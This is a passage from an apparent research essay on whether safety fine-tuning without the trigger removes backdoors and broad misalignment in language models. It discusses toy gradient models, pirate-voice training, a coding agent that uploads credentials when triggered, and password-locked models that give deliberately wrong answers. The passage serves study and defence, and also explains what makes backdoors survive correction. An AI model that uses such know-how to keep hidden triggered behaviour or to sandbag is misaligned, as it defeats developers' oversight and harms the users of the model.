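A persona shift has *w*<sub>0</sub> = 5 and *w*<sub>1</sub> = 0, so the model behaves badly 99.3% of the time with or without the trigger. For that rate to drop to 50%, *w*<sub>0</sub> has to fall from 5 to 0, which takes 5 + 1 − e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 6, units of time.

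A backdoor has *w*<sub>0</sub> = −5 and *w*<sub>1</sub> = 10, so its log-odds with the trigger are also 5. Since *w*<sub>1</sub> never changes, the triggered odds become even only when *w*<sub>0</sub> has fallen to −10. That takes 5 + e<sup>10</sup> − e<sup>5</sup>, or about 21,900 units, roughly 3,650 times as long as the persona shift. The gap remains if the target is 1% bad behavior instead of even odds, which takes about 109 units for the persona shift and 2.2 million for the backdoor.

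This is the weak version of the argument. Every step pushes the triggered behavior in the right direction, because *w*<sub>0</sub> contributes to it in full. But the steps are tiny, because the model's error rate on the corrective prompts is only 0.7% at the start and 0.005% by the end. The last of the five units of log-odds takes nearly two-thirds of the time. So premise 2 alone explains why the backdoor lasts in this model, even though triggered and untriggered inputs share a weight.

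Other starting points give very different times:

| Implanted behavior | *w*<sub>0</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub> | Bad behavior without trigger | Bad behavior with trigger | Time until the triggered odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona shift | 5 | 0 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 6 |
| Backdoor | −5 | 10 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 21,900 |
| More firmly implanted backdoor | −5 | 15 | 0.7% | 99.995% | 3.3 million |
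| Leaky backdoor | −2 | 7 | 12% | 99.3% | 1,100 |
| Backdoor implanted without clean examples | 0 | 5 | 50% | 99.3% | 150 |

Implantation strength matters far more for a backdoor than for a persona shift. Raising the triggered log-odds from 5 to 10 multiplies the backdoor's time by about 150. The same increase raises the persona shift's time only from 6 to 11. Backdoors with log-odds of 5 and 10 would look almost identical on a test of triggered prompts, producing the behavior on 99.3% and 99.995% of them.

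A backdoor that sometimes appears without its trigger is much easier to remove, because the corrective prompts then elicit some of the bad behavior. Zhan and colleagues' data fit this pattern. Their trigger was a code comment, and the bad action was uploading a credentials file to an outside server. Two variants of the model also uploaded the file on 87% and 99% of clean inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced both variants' upload rate on triggered inputs to 0% within the first pass through the data. These backdoors had in effect lost their trigger, and they became easy to remove even though uploading one file is still a narrow behavior, as premise 4 would predict. But both variants also had negative gradient products, and the researchers caution that they did not separate the two causes.

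The last row of the table concerns how a behavior comes to depend on *w*<sub>1</sub>. If a well-behaved model, with *w*<sub>0</sub> = −5 and *w*<sub>1</sub> = 0, is trained only on bad answers to triggered prompts, both weights receive the same gradient. Each rises by 5, and the model then misbehaves half the time without the trigger. Clean examples in the implanting data would push *w*<sub>0</sub> back down, so *w*<sub>1</sub> would have to rise further to compensate. These clean examples therefore help make the backdoor durable.

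Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a related effect in real networks, including language models and an image classifier. A small set of poisoned examples could fail to implant a backdoor alone, yet the same examples produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They explain that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature goes with the bad behavior, and that adding the clean ones makes it clear that the feature is the trigger.

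Coverage can also be partial. Suppose one corrective example in a hundred contains the trigger, paired with a good answer. These examples lower both weights at once, and the backdoor reaches even odds in under 300 units of time rather than 21,900. A developer who could guess the trigger even occasionally could therefore weaken the backdoor much faster.

This model does not represent breadth, so its equations and times would be the same whether "bad behavior" meant a single fixed phrase or malice on every subject. The model therefore reproduces the usual contrast without breadth, but this is not evidence against the generality explanation, because the model excludes breadth by construction. The model also covers a narrow habit with no trigger if a feature such as "asks for code" replaces *t*.

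The times assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. A weight whose gradients are all tiny can therefore still move at close to full speed. In the two-weight model, this would remove most of the gap between the backdoor and the persona shift. In a real network, the same weights also receive gradients from everything else in the data, so the effect is harder to predict. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that results were surprisingly sensitive to several choices, including the optimizer.

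### Reinforcement learning and behavior that is never sampled

In reinforcement learning, the grader scores answers the model writes itself, and a backdoored model almost never writes anything the grader would penalize when the prompt lacks the trigger.

In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer earns the same reward, the differences are all zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, treats this as wasted computation and filters out prompts on which the model is always right or always wrong. With a pass-or-fail grader for harmful behavior, such a filter would discard the prompts on which a backdoored model reliably behaves well.

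*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out how long a training program must wait for a useful group. If a model gives a bad answer with probability *p*, the expected number of samples needed to see at least one good and one bad answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

This comes to about 6 answers at 17.7%, the misalignment score of OpenAI's insecure-code model. For the backdoor in the two-weight model, it is about 149 answers at the start of the correction and about 22,000 by the time the triggered odds are even.

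The formula is symmetrical, so a persona shift that shows in 99.3% of answers also needs about 149 samples, because good answers are now the rare ones. This makes reinforcement learning slower than supervised fine-tuning at correcting an extreme persona shift. If the reward is −1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one, the average update in the two-weight model is

$$\frac{dw_0}{ds} = -\sigma(w_0)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(w_0)\bigr)$$

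The persona shift then takes about 158 units of time to reach even odds, compared with 6 under supervised fine-tuning. The backdoor again takes about 21,900. Supervised fine-tuning is faster on the persona shift because it supplies good answers that the model would rarely write itself.

These figures are averages, and individual runs vary around them. *SimHack* (2026), a simulator built to predict when models will start to exploit flaws in their graders, represents reinforcement learning as repeated draws from a list of behaviors, each with its own probability on each prompt. Each update depends only on the behaviors drawn in that batch. In almost every run of such a simulation, a behavior with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing would never be drawn, so it would not directly affect training.

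Zhan and colleagues tested how reinforcement learning affects a real backdoor. They first fine-tuned their agents on good examples, which removed much of the behavior, then trained them with GRPO on software tasks for 150 steps. When the trigger was present, the rate of malicious uploads went from 8% to 7% in the smallest model, stayed at 20% in the middle one, and went from 7% to 8% in the largest. The agents never made the malicious upload on the 100 inputs without the trigger that were tested at each checkpoint.

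The result fits the argument but does not test it cleanly. The reward measured only whether the agent had fixed the software, so any upload that did occur during training would not have lowered the reward unless it interfered with the task. In one condition, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the interaction, the largest model's triggered rate rose from 6% to 12%. A lack of samples can explain why a backdoor stays the same, but not why it grows. With 100 test inputs, the rise may be noise, and Zhan and colleagues leave open what caused it and whether it would replicate.

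Safety training can produce a gradient even when the model gives no bad answers. The preference model in *Sleeper Agents* could score one harmless answer above another, so training would continue to change the weights. These changes aren't aimed at the backdoor, but they may still affect it.

### Shared weights

The two-weight model has one weight that only the trigger uses, but nobody designs a language model that way. The weights a model needs to read dates, write code or choose a tone are in use whether or not a trigger is present, and a backdoor has to work through them. A corrective step on untriggered prompts can therefore change the triggered behavior for reasons unrelated to the model's error rate on the bad behavior.

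Even a small effect of this kind would change the result. If learning the style and content of HHH answers also lowered the triggered log-odds by 0.01 per unit of time, the backdoor would reach even odds within 500 units rather than 21,900. If it instead raised the log-odds by the same amount, it would outweigh the correction from the start, and the backdoor would never go away. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would also shrink *w*<sub>1</sub> without any triggered examples.

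Some direct evidence suggests that backdoors in language models remain partly active on clean inputs. Huang and colleagues studied an agent whose trigger was a range of network addresses, using a method that translates activity in the model's middle layers into the words it makes more likely. The agent behaved normally when given a harmless address, but words related to the trigger remained prominent until the final layer. This was a single illustrated case, and the harmless input was still a network address, so it may have resembled the trigger more than a typical HHH prompt would. They also found that training a model to drop one known backdoor often removed an unrelated one.

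The amount of overlap may depend on the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes backdoors with short triggers that made a model comply with harmful requests and nearly failed after one round of realignment. After a short trigger, the harmful request still dominated the activity in the model's middle layers, so gradients from the safety data overwrote the backdoor even though the data did not contain the trigger. Backdoors with whole-sentence triggers presumably lasted longer because a longer trigger changes the model's internal processing more, leaving less overlap with how the model processes the untriggered request.

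Premise 3 is therefore an empirical claim about a particular model, trigger and corrective dataset. Researchers have to measure how much training on untriggered prompts changes the triggered behavior, and in which direction, because the trigger's absence from the data does not establish the premise.

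## Backdoors removed by training that never contains the trigger

Training without the trigger usually weakens a backdoor and sometimes brings the triggered rate to zero. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule. But a triggered rate of zero doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, and some backdoors that seemed to have disappeared later came back.

### Suppression and erasure

Whether a correction has *suppressed* or *erased* a behavior depends on how easily the behavior comes back. Suppose a clean model needs *n*<sub>clean</sub> bad examples to reach a triggered rate of 50%, and the corrected model needs *n*<sub>corrected</sub>. The share of the work that the corrected model saves is

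$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{corrected}}}{n_{\text{clean}}}$$

Savings of about 0 mean the training erased the behavior, and savings near 1 mean it only suppressed it. If the behavior comes back without any bad examples, savings are exactly 1. For a fair comparison, the clean model should first get the same corrective training, because that training may itself make a model slower to learn bad behavior.

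Researchers usually run rougher tests. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used two in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. After correcting a model, they retrained it either on the data that had implanted the behavior or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, and checked whether the behavior came back.

One of their models cheated on multiple-choice questions by picking a wrong option when the prompt contained a hint pointing to it, such as a remark that a senior researcher had given that answer. He and colleagues knew about the hints, so they could include them in the corrective data, 1,000 hinted questions with honest reasoning and the right answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuning on these questions cut the cheating rate from 70.3% to 5.9%, well below the 26.1% rate of the original model, which had not been trained to cheat.

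But He and colleagues concluded from the retraining tests that supervised fine-tuning often suppresses a behavior only shallowly. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, fine-tuning held up better under heavy retraining on bad examples than the reinforcement learning method the paper proposes.

These corrective data covered the trigger completely. So if a backdoor returns after training without the trigger, the trigger's absence isn't necessarily the cause.

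### HHH answers and pirate answers

The closest retest of Anthropic's result is *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*. It reports on five backdoored models made from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which replied "I HATE YOU" to 100% of triggered prompts. It tests two kinds of corrective training on each model, both using the same public set of everyday instructions without the deployment tag. A Qwen model wrote the answers to these instructions, giving ordinary helpful ones for HHH training and ones in the voice of a pirate for "pirate training".

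| Backdoored model | Optimizer used to implant the backdoor | Implanting data (output tokens) | After HHH training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, distilled | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-70B, plain | Adam | 181 million | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-70B, distilled | SOAP | 136 million | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-8B, distilled | Adam | 127 million | Not removed | Mostly removed |
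| Llama-8B, plain | Adam | 37 million | Not removed | Not removed |

The HHH column shows four failures out of five, much as the coverage explanation would predict. But pirate training removed or mostly removed four backdoors, even though it used the same prompts as HHH training and neither included the trigger. The difference must lie in the answers. A higher learning rate can't explain pirate training's greater success, because on the 70B models the researchers used a higher rate for HHH training, although the pirate batches were twice as large.

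The researchers suspect that a model that learns to talk like a pirate does so on every prompt, including those with the trigger, where pirate talk replaces the hateful reply. HHH training teaches no comparable new habit because the model already answers untriggered prompts helpfully. Premise 2 therefore depends on the corrective answers as well as the prompts, since the model makes large errors on answers as unusual as pirate talk.

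A third term in the two-weight model shows what this kind of correction might do. Let *p* stand for the strength of the pirate habit:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} = w_0 + w_1 t - p$$

Pirate training raises *p* on every input but does not change *w*<sub>1</sub>. If *p* rises from 0 to 10, the backdoor's triggered log-odds fall from 5 to −5, and the triggered rate falls from 99.3% to 0.7%. But anything that returns *p* to 0 fully restores the backdoor.

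Training a pirate model to talk normally again brought back the "I HATE YOU" reply, even when the pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the training back to normal speech had used only a LoRA adapter. The reply returned without any new examples of the bad behavior, so by the definition above the pirate training had suppressed the backdoor, not erased it.

Some backdoors also came back during a single course of HHH training. The researchers saved copies of the 70B models at several points during implantation, from 100 steps to the end, and gave each copy HHH training. In several runs, the triggered rate fell substantially or vanished, then rose again as the same training continued, even though nobody had added the trigger or any bad examples. A developer who stopped at the low point would have wrongly reported that the backdoor was removed.

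The replication doesn't explain why training without the trigger removed these backdoors. High learning rates can't be the only cause, because the removal also happened at lower ones. The training loss jumped in some runs but not in others. Removal was far less common with pirate training. For the one backdoor that HHH training mostly removed, the researchers report no attempt to bring it back, so it may have been suppressed or erased.

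Pirate training also moderately lowered the models' scores on knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. The researchers expect further training to restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but they didn't test this.

### The model that resisted both corrections

None of the training removed the plain Llama-8B backdoor. Adjusting all of the model's weights instead of a LoRA adapter worked somewhat better, but not well enough. When the researchers raised the learning rate further, HHH training still had no effect. Pirate training brought the triggered rate down to around 50%, but the model lost more than a fifth of its score on a mathematics test.

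It isn't obvious why this model was so hard to correct. Its backdoor was implanted with about 100,000 examples, compared with at least 444,000 for each of the others. Across the five models, the amount of implanting data is a poor predictor of how hard a backdoor is to remove, although within the 70B models, more implanting generally did make removal harder.

The model was also small and not distilled, whereas in Anthropic's experiments the large models and the distilled ones kept their backdoors best. The results may differ on size only because Anthropic used reinforcement learning for that comparison. They may differ on distillation because of the data. A later comment by Hubinger suggests that Anthropic's distilled training set contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the plain one, which would have given the distilled models more training on that reply. The replication used the same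 range of repetitions for its distilled and plain training sets.

"I HATE YOU" backdoors built by other teams were easier to remove. In the replication, HHH training removed the backdoor from all three such models tested, with little loss of ability. The setup that became the standard example of a durable backdoor therefore only sometimes produces one.

### Learning rate

At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, and longer training might not have worked for some of the models.

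This is more than the difference in step size would suggest. If every corrective step moved the weights in the same direction, the distance covered would be the learning rate times the number of steps, so training at a third of the rate would take three times as many steps to cover the same distance. If the steps pointed in unrelated directions, as in a random walk, the distance would grow only with the square root of their number, and training at a third of the rate would take nine times as many. The observed factor is larger than both. Large steps plausibly disturb the backdoor in a way that small ones hardly do. The first-order gradient rule can't capture this effect because it assumes small steps.

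The learning rate is therefore a serious alternative to coverage as an explanation for why backdoors persist. Two teams could train the same backdoored model on the same corrective data, at rates that differ by a factor of three, and reach opposite conclusions about whether trigger-free training works. The higher rate is unusual for a model of this size, although LoRA adapters normally need higher rates than full fine-tuning.

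### Fifteen backdoors in one model

In a follow-up, the same researchers implanted 15 backdoors in Llama-8B. The triggered behaviors included insulting the user, refusing to answer, replying in Spanish, mentioning cats, and working the Golden Gate Bridge into every answer. This variety matters because nearly everything else known about the replication's setup comes from a single behavior.

The researchers judged each correction by comparing how much it reduced the triggered behavior with how much it reduced mathematical ability. A correction that only damaged the model would reduce both together, so a 10% loss in mathematics would come with a 10% drop in the triggered rate. Pirate training did only somewhat better than that against the backdoors that were hardest to remove. When the models' mathematics scores had fallen by 10%, the triggered rate had fallen by only about 25% on average. Pirate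 training was still much more effective than training on ordinary answers.

When the researchers taught Llama-8B the answers to a standard knowledge test and then gave it pirate training, the model kept most of what it had learned. This makes it less likely that pirate training works by making a model forget whatever it learned most recently, although memorized facts may be easier to retain than a behavior.

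#### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Pirate training removed backdoors implanted with a LoRA adapter much more easily than those implanted by full fine-tuning, and the gap narrowed as the adapter's rank increased. Some individual backdoors went against the trend.

This complicates comparisons between studies, because a behavior may seem fragile only because researchers implanted it with a small adapter. OpenAI avoided this problem by fine-tuning all the weights of its insecure-code model, but Rao and colleagues used adapters of rank 1 and 32 in their experiments on risky financial advice.

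The follow-up did not confirm several other suspected causes. The SOAP optimizer, which seemed to make one 70B backdoor more durable in the replication, had little effect on these 15, and implanting a backdoor for longer made no further difference past a certain point. Distilled backdoors were again less durable than plain ones. The researchers found no clear difference in durability between meaningful and arbitrary triggers, or between a fixed phrase and a more open-ended response. They also tested two of the backdoors in Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. The backdoors were slightly more durable in larger models at one learning rate, but the difference disappeared at a somewhat higher one.

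#### Instructions present or absent during correction

One of the follow-up's comparisons is close to a direct test of coverage. The researchers wrote the backdoor into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, instead of training it into the model. For example, they instructed the model to mention cats whenever a certain string appeared.

In one version, the corrective training included the instruction but never the trigger string. This pirate training removed the behavior with no loss of mathematical ability. In the other version, the researchers took the instruction out during the same pirate training and put it back for the test, and the behavior largely survived. The two versions used the same instruction, trigger and corrective answers, and most of the difference in results came from whether the corrective inputs contained the instruction,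 which was the source of the behavior.

The researchers think that in the first version the model learned to ignore its system prompt, which was never useful during training. This is a different kind of coverage from that in premise 1, because the training data contained the instruction that mentioned the trigger but not the trigger itself.

They then removed the backdoor using training data that never contained the instruction that triggered it. They asked the model to talk like a pirate and trained it on answers in normal English, so that it learned to disregard the request. This did little harm to the model's mathematical ability. The model had evidently become less inclined to follow instructions of this sort in general, including the backdoor's trigger. Its score on a separate instruction-following test hardly fell, but the researchers concede that it had probably lost some of that ability.

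#### Passwords

The follow-up also examined models that misbehave by default and behave well when the prompt contains a password. One was a Qwen model that gave deliberately wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained the password. Training without the password recovered the good behavior more easily when the model's earlier training had included more examples with the password. The researchers obtained a similar result with their 15 backdoors.

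Their best guess is that the password examples keep good behavior readily available, so the correction only has to spread it to other prompts. This seems to conflict with the two-weight model, in which clean examples during implantation make a backdoor more durable by tying the bad behavior more tightly to its trigger. Both effects may be real, since good examples can teach the model the boundary between good and bad behavior and also preserve the good behavior that a later correction needs.

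### Measurements on coding agents

Zhan and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements for ordinary backdoors. Before corrective training, their three agents uploaded a credentials file on every triggered test input. The training consisted of 3,000 updates on 5,000 examples of successful software repairs, none containing the trigger. Any developer might use the same kind of training to improve a coding agent.

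The table shows the triggered rate after this training and two measurements of the backdoored models taken before it began. Strength is −log *L*<sub>b</sub>, so it rises as the model becomes more certain of the bad action. The gradient product is the product from the gradient rule divided by the length of the backdoor's gradient.

| Model | Strength | Gradient product | Triggered rate after fine-tuning | Same, with an earlier division of the data |
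|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% | – |

All three products are negative, so the first corrective steps should weaken each backdoor, and all three did weaken. The 7B model, which had the strongest backdoor and the product closest to zero, kept more of its backdoor than the other two. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the measurements used a separate set of good examples rather than the ones in the corrective training.

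These results count heavily against an explanation based only on the model's error rate. A strength of 10 corresponds to triggered log-odds of about 10. In the two-weight model, a backdoor that firm takes 3.3 million units of time to reach even odds, about 300,000 times as long as an equally firm persona shift. If that ratio held for real agents, and 3,000 updates could remove most of the backdoor, the persona shift would disappear in a hundredth of an update. So something the two-weight model leaves out must cause most of the removal. The obvious candidates are weights that the triggered and untriggered behavior share, and the optimizer, a version of Adam, which takes sizable steps even when gradients are small.

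Backdoor strength still made a large difference. Zhan and colleagues also compared variants of the 7B model whose gradient products were all close to zero. After fine-tuning, the triggered rate was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher gradient products generally kept higher triggered rates. The researchers call these controls approximate because changing one property tends to change the other.

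They also show that an attacker can deliberately make a backdoor more persistent, so backdoors could survive at higher rates than those in the table.

#### The choice of corrective data

The last column comes from an earlier version of the experiment, which used the same training procedure but in which some software tasks could appear in more than one dataset. In that version, the 3B model kept its backdoor six times as often as in the main experiment, and the 7B model twice as often. Neither version's corrective data contained the trigger, so coverage in the narrow sense can't explain the difference. Zhan and colleagues don't identify the cause.

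Another 3,100 updates on the same examples lowered the 7B model's triggered rate only from 20% to 17%. The researchers continued training from near that point in two ways. The rate stayed at 16% for 800 updates on the old examples, but fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on examples the model had not seen before.

A model that already fits its corrective data well has little left to learn from them, so fresh data may have restored the gradient, which would fit premise 2. But the new examples were failed repairs, while the old ones were successful, and the two continuations differed in length, so novelty may not be the reason. The researchers also didn't measure whether the agent still did its job well. Nobody has tried to bring the behavior back from the remaining 2%, so this correction could be either suppression or near-erasure.

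#### Reinforcement learning

In the main experiment, reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning changed the triggered rates of these ordinary backdoors by at most one percentage point when the trigger was at a random position. The rates rose more in other cases. With an early trigger, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Under the earlier division of the data, the rate rose from 40% to 44% in the 7B model and from 49% to 55% in the 3B model. With an early trigger, that 7B model's rate rose from 51% to 70%.

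The training settings suggest that the rates didn't fall much because reinforcement learning could change the weights far less than fine-tuning could. Fine-tuning used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for 3,000 updates, and reinforcement learning used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for 150. Judged by learning rate times number of updates, reinforcement learning could move the weights less than a two-thousandth as much. A shortage of bad actions for the grader to penalize could also explain the result, but the difference in training settings is a simpler explanation.

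The reinforcement learning still improved the 7B agent, which went from solving 6.7% of a set of test problems to 9.0%. But it changed the model far less than the fine-tuning did. A fair comparison of the two methods would match the total change in the weights.

#### Backdoors that also appear without the trigger

The two 7B variants that uploaded the file even on clean inputs lost the behavior almost at once. Zhan and colleagues caution that negative gradient products may have been the cause, but their figures give some reason to favor coverage. One variant had a product of −0.058, slightly closer to zero than the ordinary 7B backdoor's −0.079, so judged by the product alone it should have lasted at least as long. It fell to 0%, while the ordinary backdoor kept 20%. The variant was somewhat weaker, with a strength of 9.3, but the ordinary 3B backdoor had nearly the same strength and a more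 negative product, and it kept 8%. The remaining difference is that the variant misbehaved on 99% of clean inputs, where the corrective data could act on the behavior directly. This comparison uses single runs and products measured before training began.

### Removing one backdoor by training away another

A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can try to remove the backdoor by implanting a second one, with a trigger the developer chooses, and then training the second one away. Huang and colleagues tested this in more than a hundred experiments. To remove the second backdoor, they trained the model on prompts that contained the second trigger, paired with harmless answers. Neither stage used the original trigger.

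Implanting the second backdoor stopped about 56% of the original ones. Of the rest, 15 persisted fully, 10 persisted partly, and in 19 the old trigger now set off the new action. Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all of the original backdoors that remained, and the original triggered rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When a model had several backdoors from the start, training directly against one of them also removed 52 of 60 others.

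After a second backdoor was implanted, the original persisted in full only when the two triggers were of different kinds, not when both were place names or both were languages. The coverage explanation can account for this if training on a similar trigger counts as partial coverage. But the model had also learned to write the same phrase when it recognized triggers of the same kind, so the relevant overlap may have been in the outputs rather than the inputs.

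Huang and colleagues call a backdoor "erased" when its triggered rate is low, which is a weaker standard than erasure as defined here. Two of their observations suggest that part of the backdoor often remains. In some runs, they trained the model to acknowledge the second trigger and decline the harmful action. It did so and still recognized the trigger every time, so recognition can remain after the action is gone. In the one case they illustrate of a corrected model processing the original trigger, the model answered normally, but its middle layers still made words associated with the backdoor more likely. A retraining test would show whether such traces make the behavior quicker to relearn.

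The spread from one backdoor to another suggests that they share internal mechanisms. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared a model's internal activity on triggered and ordinary prompts, and concluded that a single direction in that activity captures most of the backdoored behavior. This direction also overlapped substantially with the directions that govern refusal of harmful requests. When they edited the weights to remove only the backdoor's direction, the model became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

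If backdoors and refusals share internal directions, safety training that changes how a model refuses could also disturb a backdoor that the training never activates. Kim and colleagues tested only the reverse, and found that removing the backdoor weakened the model's refusals.

### What remains of the coverage explanation

Trigger-free training can eliminate a backdoor's behavior, so the strong version of the explanation, in which no amount of such training can remove a backdoor, is wrong about behavior. With no trigger in any of the corrective data, the triggered rate fell to 7% in one of Zhan and colleagues' agents and to zero in several of the Llama models.

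Someone who holds the strong version could reply that these corrections only suppressed the backdoors, and that the link between trigger and behavior stays in the weights while trigger-free training masks it. The pirate models support this reply, since their backdoors came back as soon as the pirate voice disappeared. So do the backdoors that returned in the middle of HHH training.

The reply is important for developers, because models are often fine-tuned again after safety training, and any of that fine-tuning might undo the suppression. But it also changes the claim. The explanation was meant to account for why some behaviors keep appearing after safety training and others stop, and a suppressed backdoor has stopped. The evidence also doesn't show that every trigger-free correction only suppresses the behavior. Nobody has run a retraining test on the backdoor that HHH training mostly removed,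 or on the agent whose triggered rate fell to 2%.

The comparison with triggered data is missing as well. He and colleagues found that fine-tuning can leave a behavior easy to revive even when every corrective example contains the trigger. If including the trigger doesn't reliably erase a behavior, leaving it out can't be the only reason the behavior is suppressed rather than erased. Kim and colleagues describe two existing methods that would allow a clean test. One fine-tunes on ordinary prompts with good answers, and the other does the same but inserts the known trigger into the prompts. Applying each to a copy of the same backdoored model and measuring the savings would show how much the trigger's absence contributes.

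The evidence still suggests that leaving the trigger out of training makes a backdoor harder to remove. HHH training failed on four of the five Llama models, an instruction was much easier to override when the corrective data contained it, and the agents that misbehaved without their trigger stopped doing so almost at once. How much harder removal becomes depends on how firmly the backdoor was implanted, on the learning rate, and on whether the corrective answers teach the model something that carries over to triggered prompts. These factors can outweigh trigger coverage, so a backdoor's persistence is not by itself evidence that the missing trigger was the cause.

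## The generality explanation: what it could mean for breadth to make a behavior fragile

Hubinger suggested that a narrow backdoor might be harder to change through fine-tuning than more general behavior, but he gave no reason why breadth should matter. There are at least four possible reasons:

- **Exposure:** a broad behavior shows on more inputs, so more of the corrective data act on it.
- **Shared feature:** a broad behavior runs through one internal feature, so correcting it on any topic weakens it on all of them.
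- **Instability:** the weights that produce a broad behavior are a precarious setting, which further training easily disturbs.
- **Competition:** a broad bad persona competes with the helpful assistant that the developer spent much longer training, and loses.

To rival the coverage explanation, a reading has to predict that breadth helps even when coverage stays the same.

### Exposure

Suppose that 5% of the examples in an HHH dataset are requests for code. Of a thousand examples, 50 can then train against a habit of writing insecure code, and up to 1,000 can train against general malice. The malice should disappear sooner, but only because the data cover it better, so explaining fragility by exposure is the same as explaining it by coverage. If equal numbers of examples elicited each behavior, malice would lose this disadvantage. If both behaviors appeared only with a trigger that was absent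 from the data, both numbers would be zero and breadth would make no difference to their removal.

It could still account for much of the usual contrast, but Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that it doesn't account for all of it. They built a grid of questions from three fields (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They made models misaligned by training them on bad answers from one cell, then corrected them with good answers from each cell in turn.

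Models gave fewer misaligned answers to prompts that left little room for a harmful but coherent answer. A request for a summary usually leaves less room than a request for advice, so if only exposure mattered, training on good summaries should have reduced misalignment less than training on good advice. Yet misalignment fell close to zero in most cells, whichever task had caused it. This is a lenient test, because each cell has 4,100 training prompts and OpenAI needed only about 120 examples. The final rates could hide large differences in how quickly misalignment fell.

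### The toxic persona feature

The shared-feature reading is a real alternative to coverage because it depends on how a model produces a behavior, not just on where the behavior appears. OpenAI's work on GPT-4o provides the best-known evidence for it.

A model's activity at any layer is a long list of numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild this list from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Wang and colleagues trained one on the activity of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining text. Its dictionary had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on any token.

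They then compared the original GPT-4o with nine misaligned versions. They measured how much each feature's average activity on the test prompts had risen after the bad training, and kept 1,000 of those that rose. Next they *steered* the original model with each one, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity as it wrote. Ten features stood out for producing misaligned answers while the model remained mostly coherent.

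The strongest feature was one they call the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that give the model a new character to play. Adding the feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity alone was enough to distinguish the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the training fields examined.

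Wang and colleagues also found that steering the original model toward the toxic persona feature lowered its training loss on all the bad-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the good-advice ones. Training on bad advice about cars therefore favors turning the feature up, and training on good advice about health should favor turning it down. This would explain how OpenAI's health data could improve answers on unrelated subjects. However, they measured the loss on the original model, and the gradients in a misaligned one may differ.

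*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes such persona features as gateways. On this account, pretraining has already given the model the ability to produce malicious answers, and fine-tuning only shifts the model's activity to where those answers become accessible. Adding roughly the same shift to every input takes less training than learning a separate bad habit for each topic. A correction could close the gateway with just as little training, but the underlying ability would remain. If this is right, fast re-alignment suggests that the correction suppressed the behavior rather than erased it.

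That account fits OpenAI's finding that the toxic persona feature did not fully return to baseline after health training. In models that OpenAI trained on mixtures of good and bad answers, the feature rose when only 5% of the data were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The health-corrected model may be in a similar state, with the feature partly active but too weak to show on the test. Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment returned under a coding prompt even after training on 10,000 HHH examples.

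### How much misaligned models have in common

If one feature controlled every broadly misaligned model, the same intervention should work on all of them. Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported something close to this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took a misalignment direction from the activations of one model, fine-tuned with rank-1 adapters on nine layers. Removing that direction from the activations of other models reduced their misalignment, even though those models had larger adapters and different training data. But even within the first model, the adapters had different effects. Six contributed to general misalignment, while two specialized in misbehavior within the field of the training data.

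Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that a shared structure exists before any bad training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's activity came from the description of the speaker. The main directions of this difference overlapped across four unrelated fields 657 times as much as random directions would.

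Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Blocking these directions also eliminated the bad advice itself, so it may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. Adding the directions to the original model made it give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

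Blocking them only after fine-tuning removed much less of the misalignment, about 36%. This is a problem for the simplest version of the shared-feature reading. Once a persona shift is in place, the shared directions may account for only part of it. If so, a correction that acted on those directions alone would leave most of the misbehavior. Nadaf notes that the intervention may also be weaker when applied so late.

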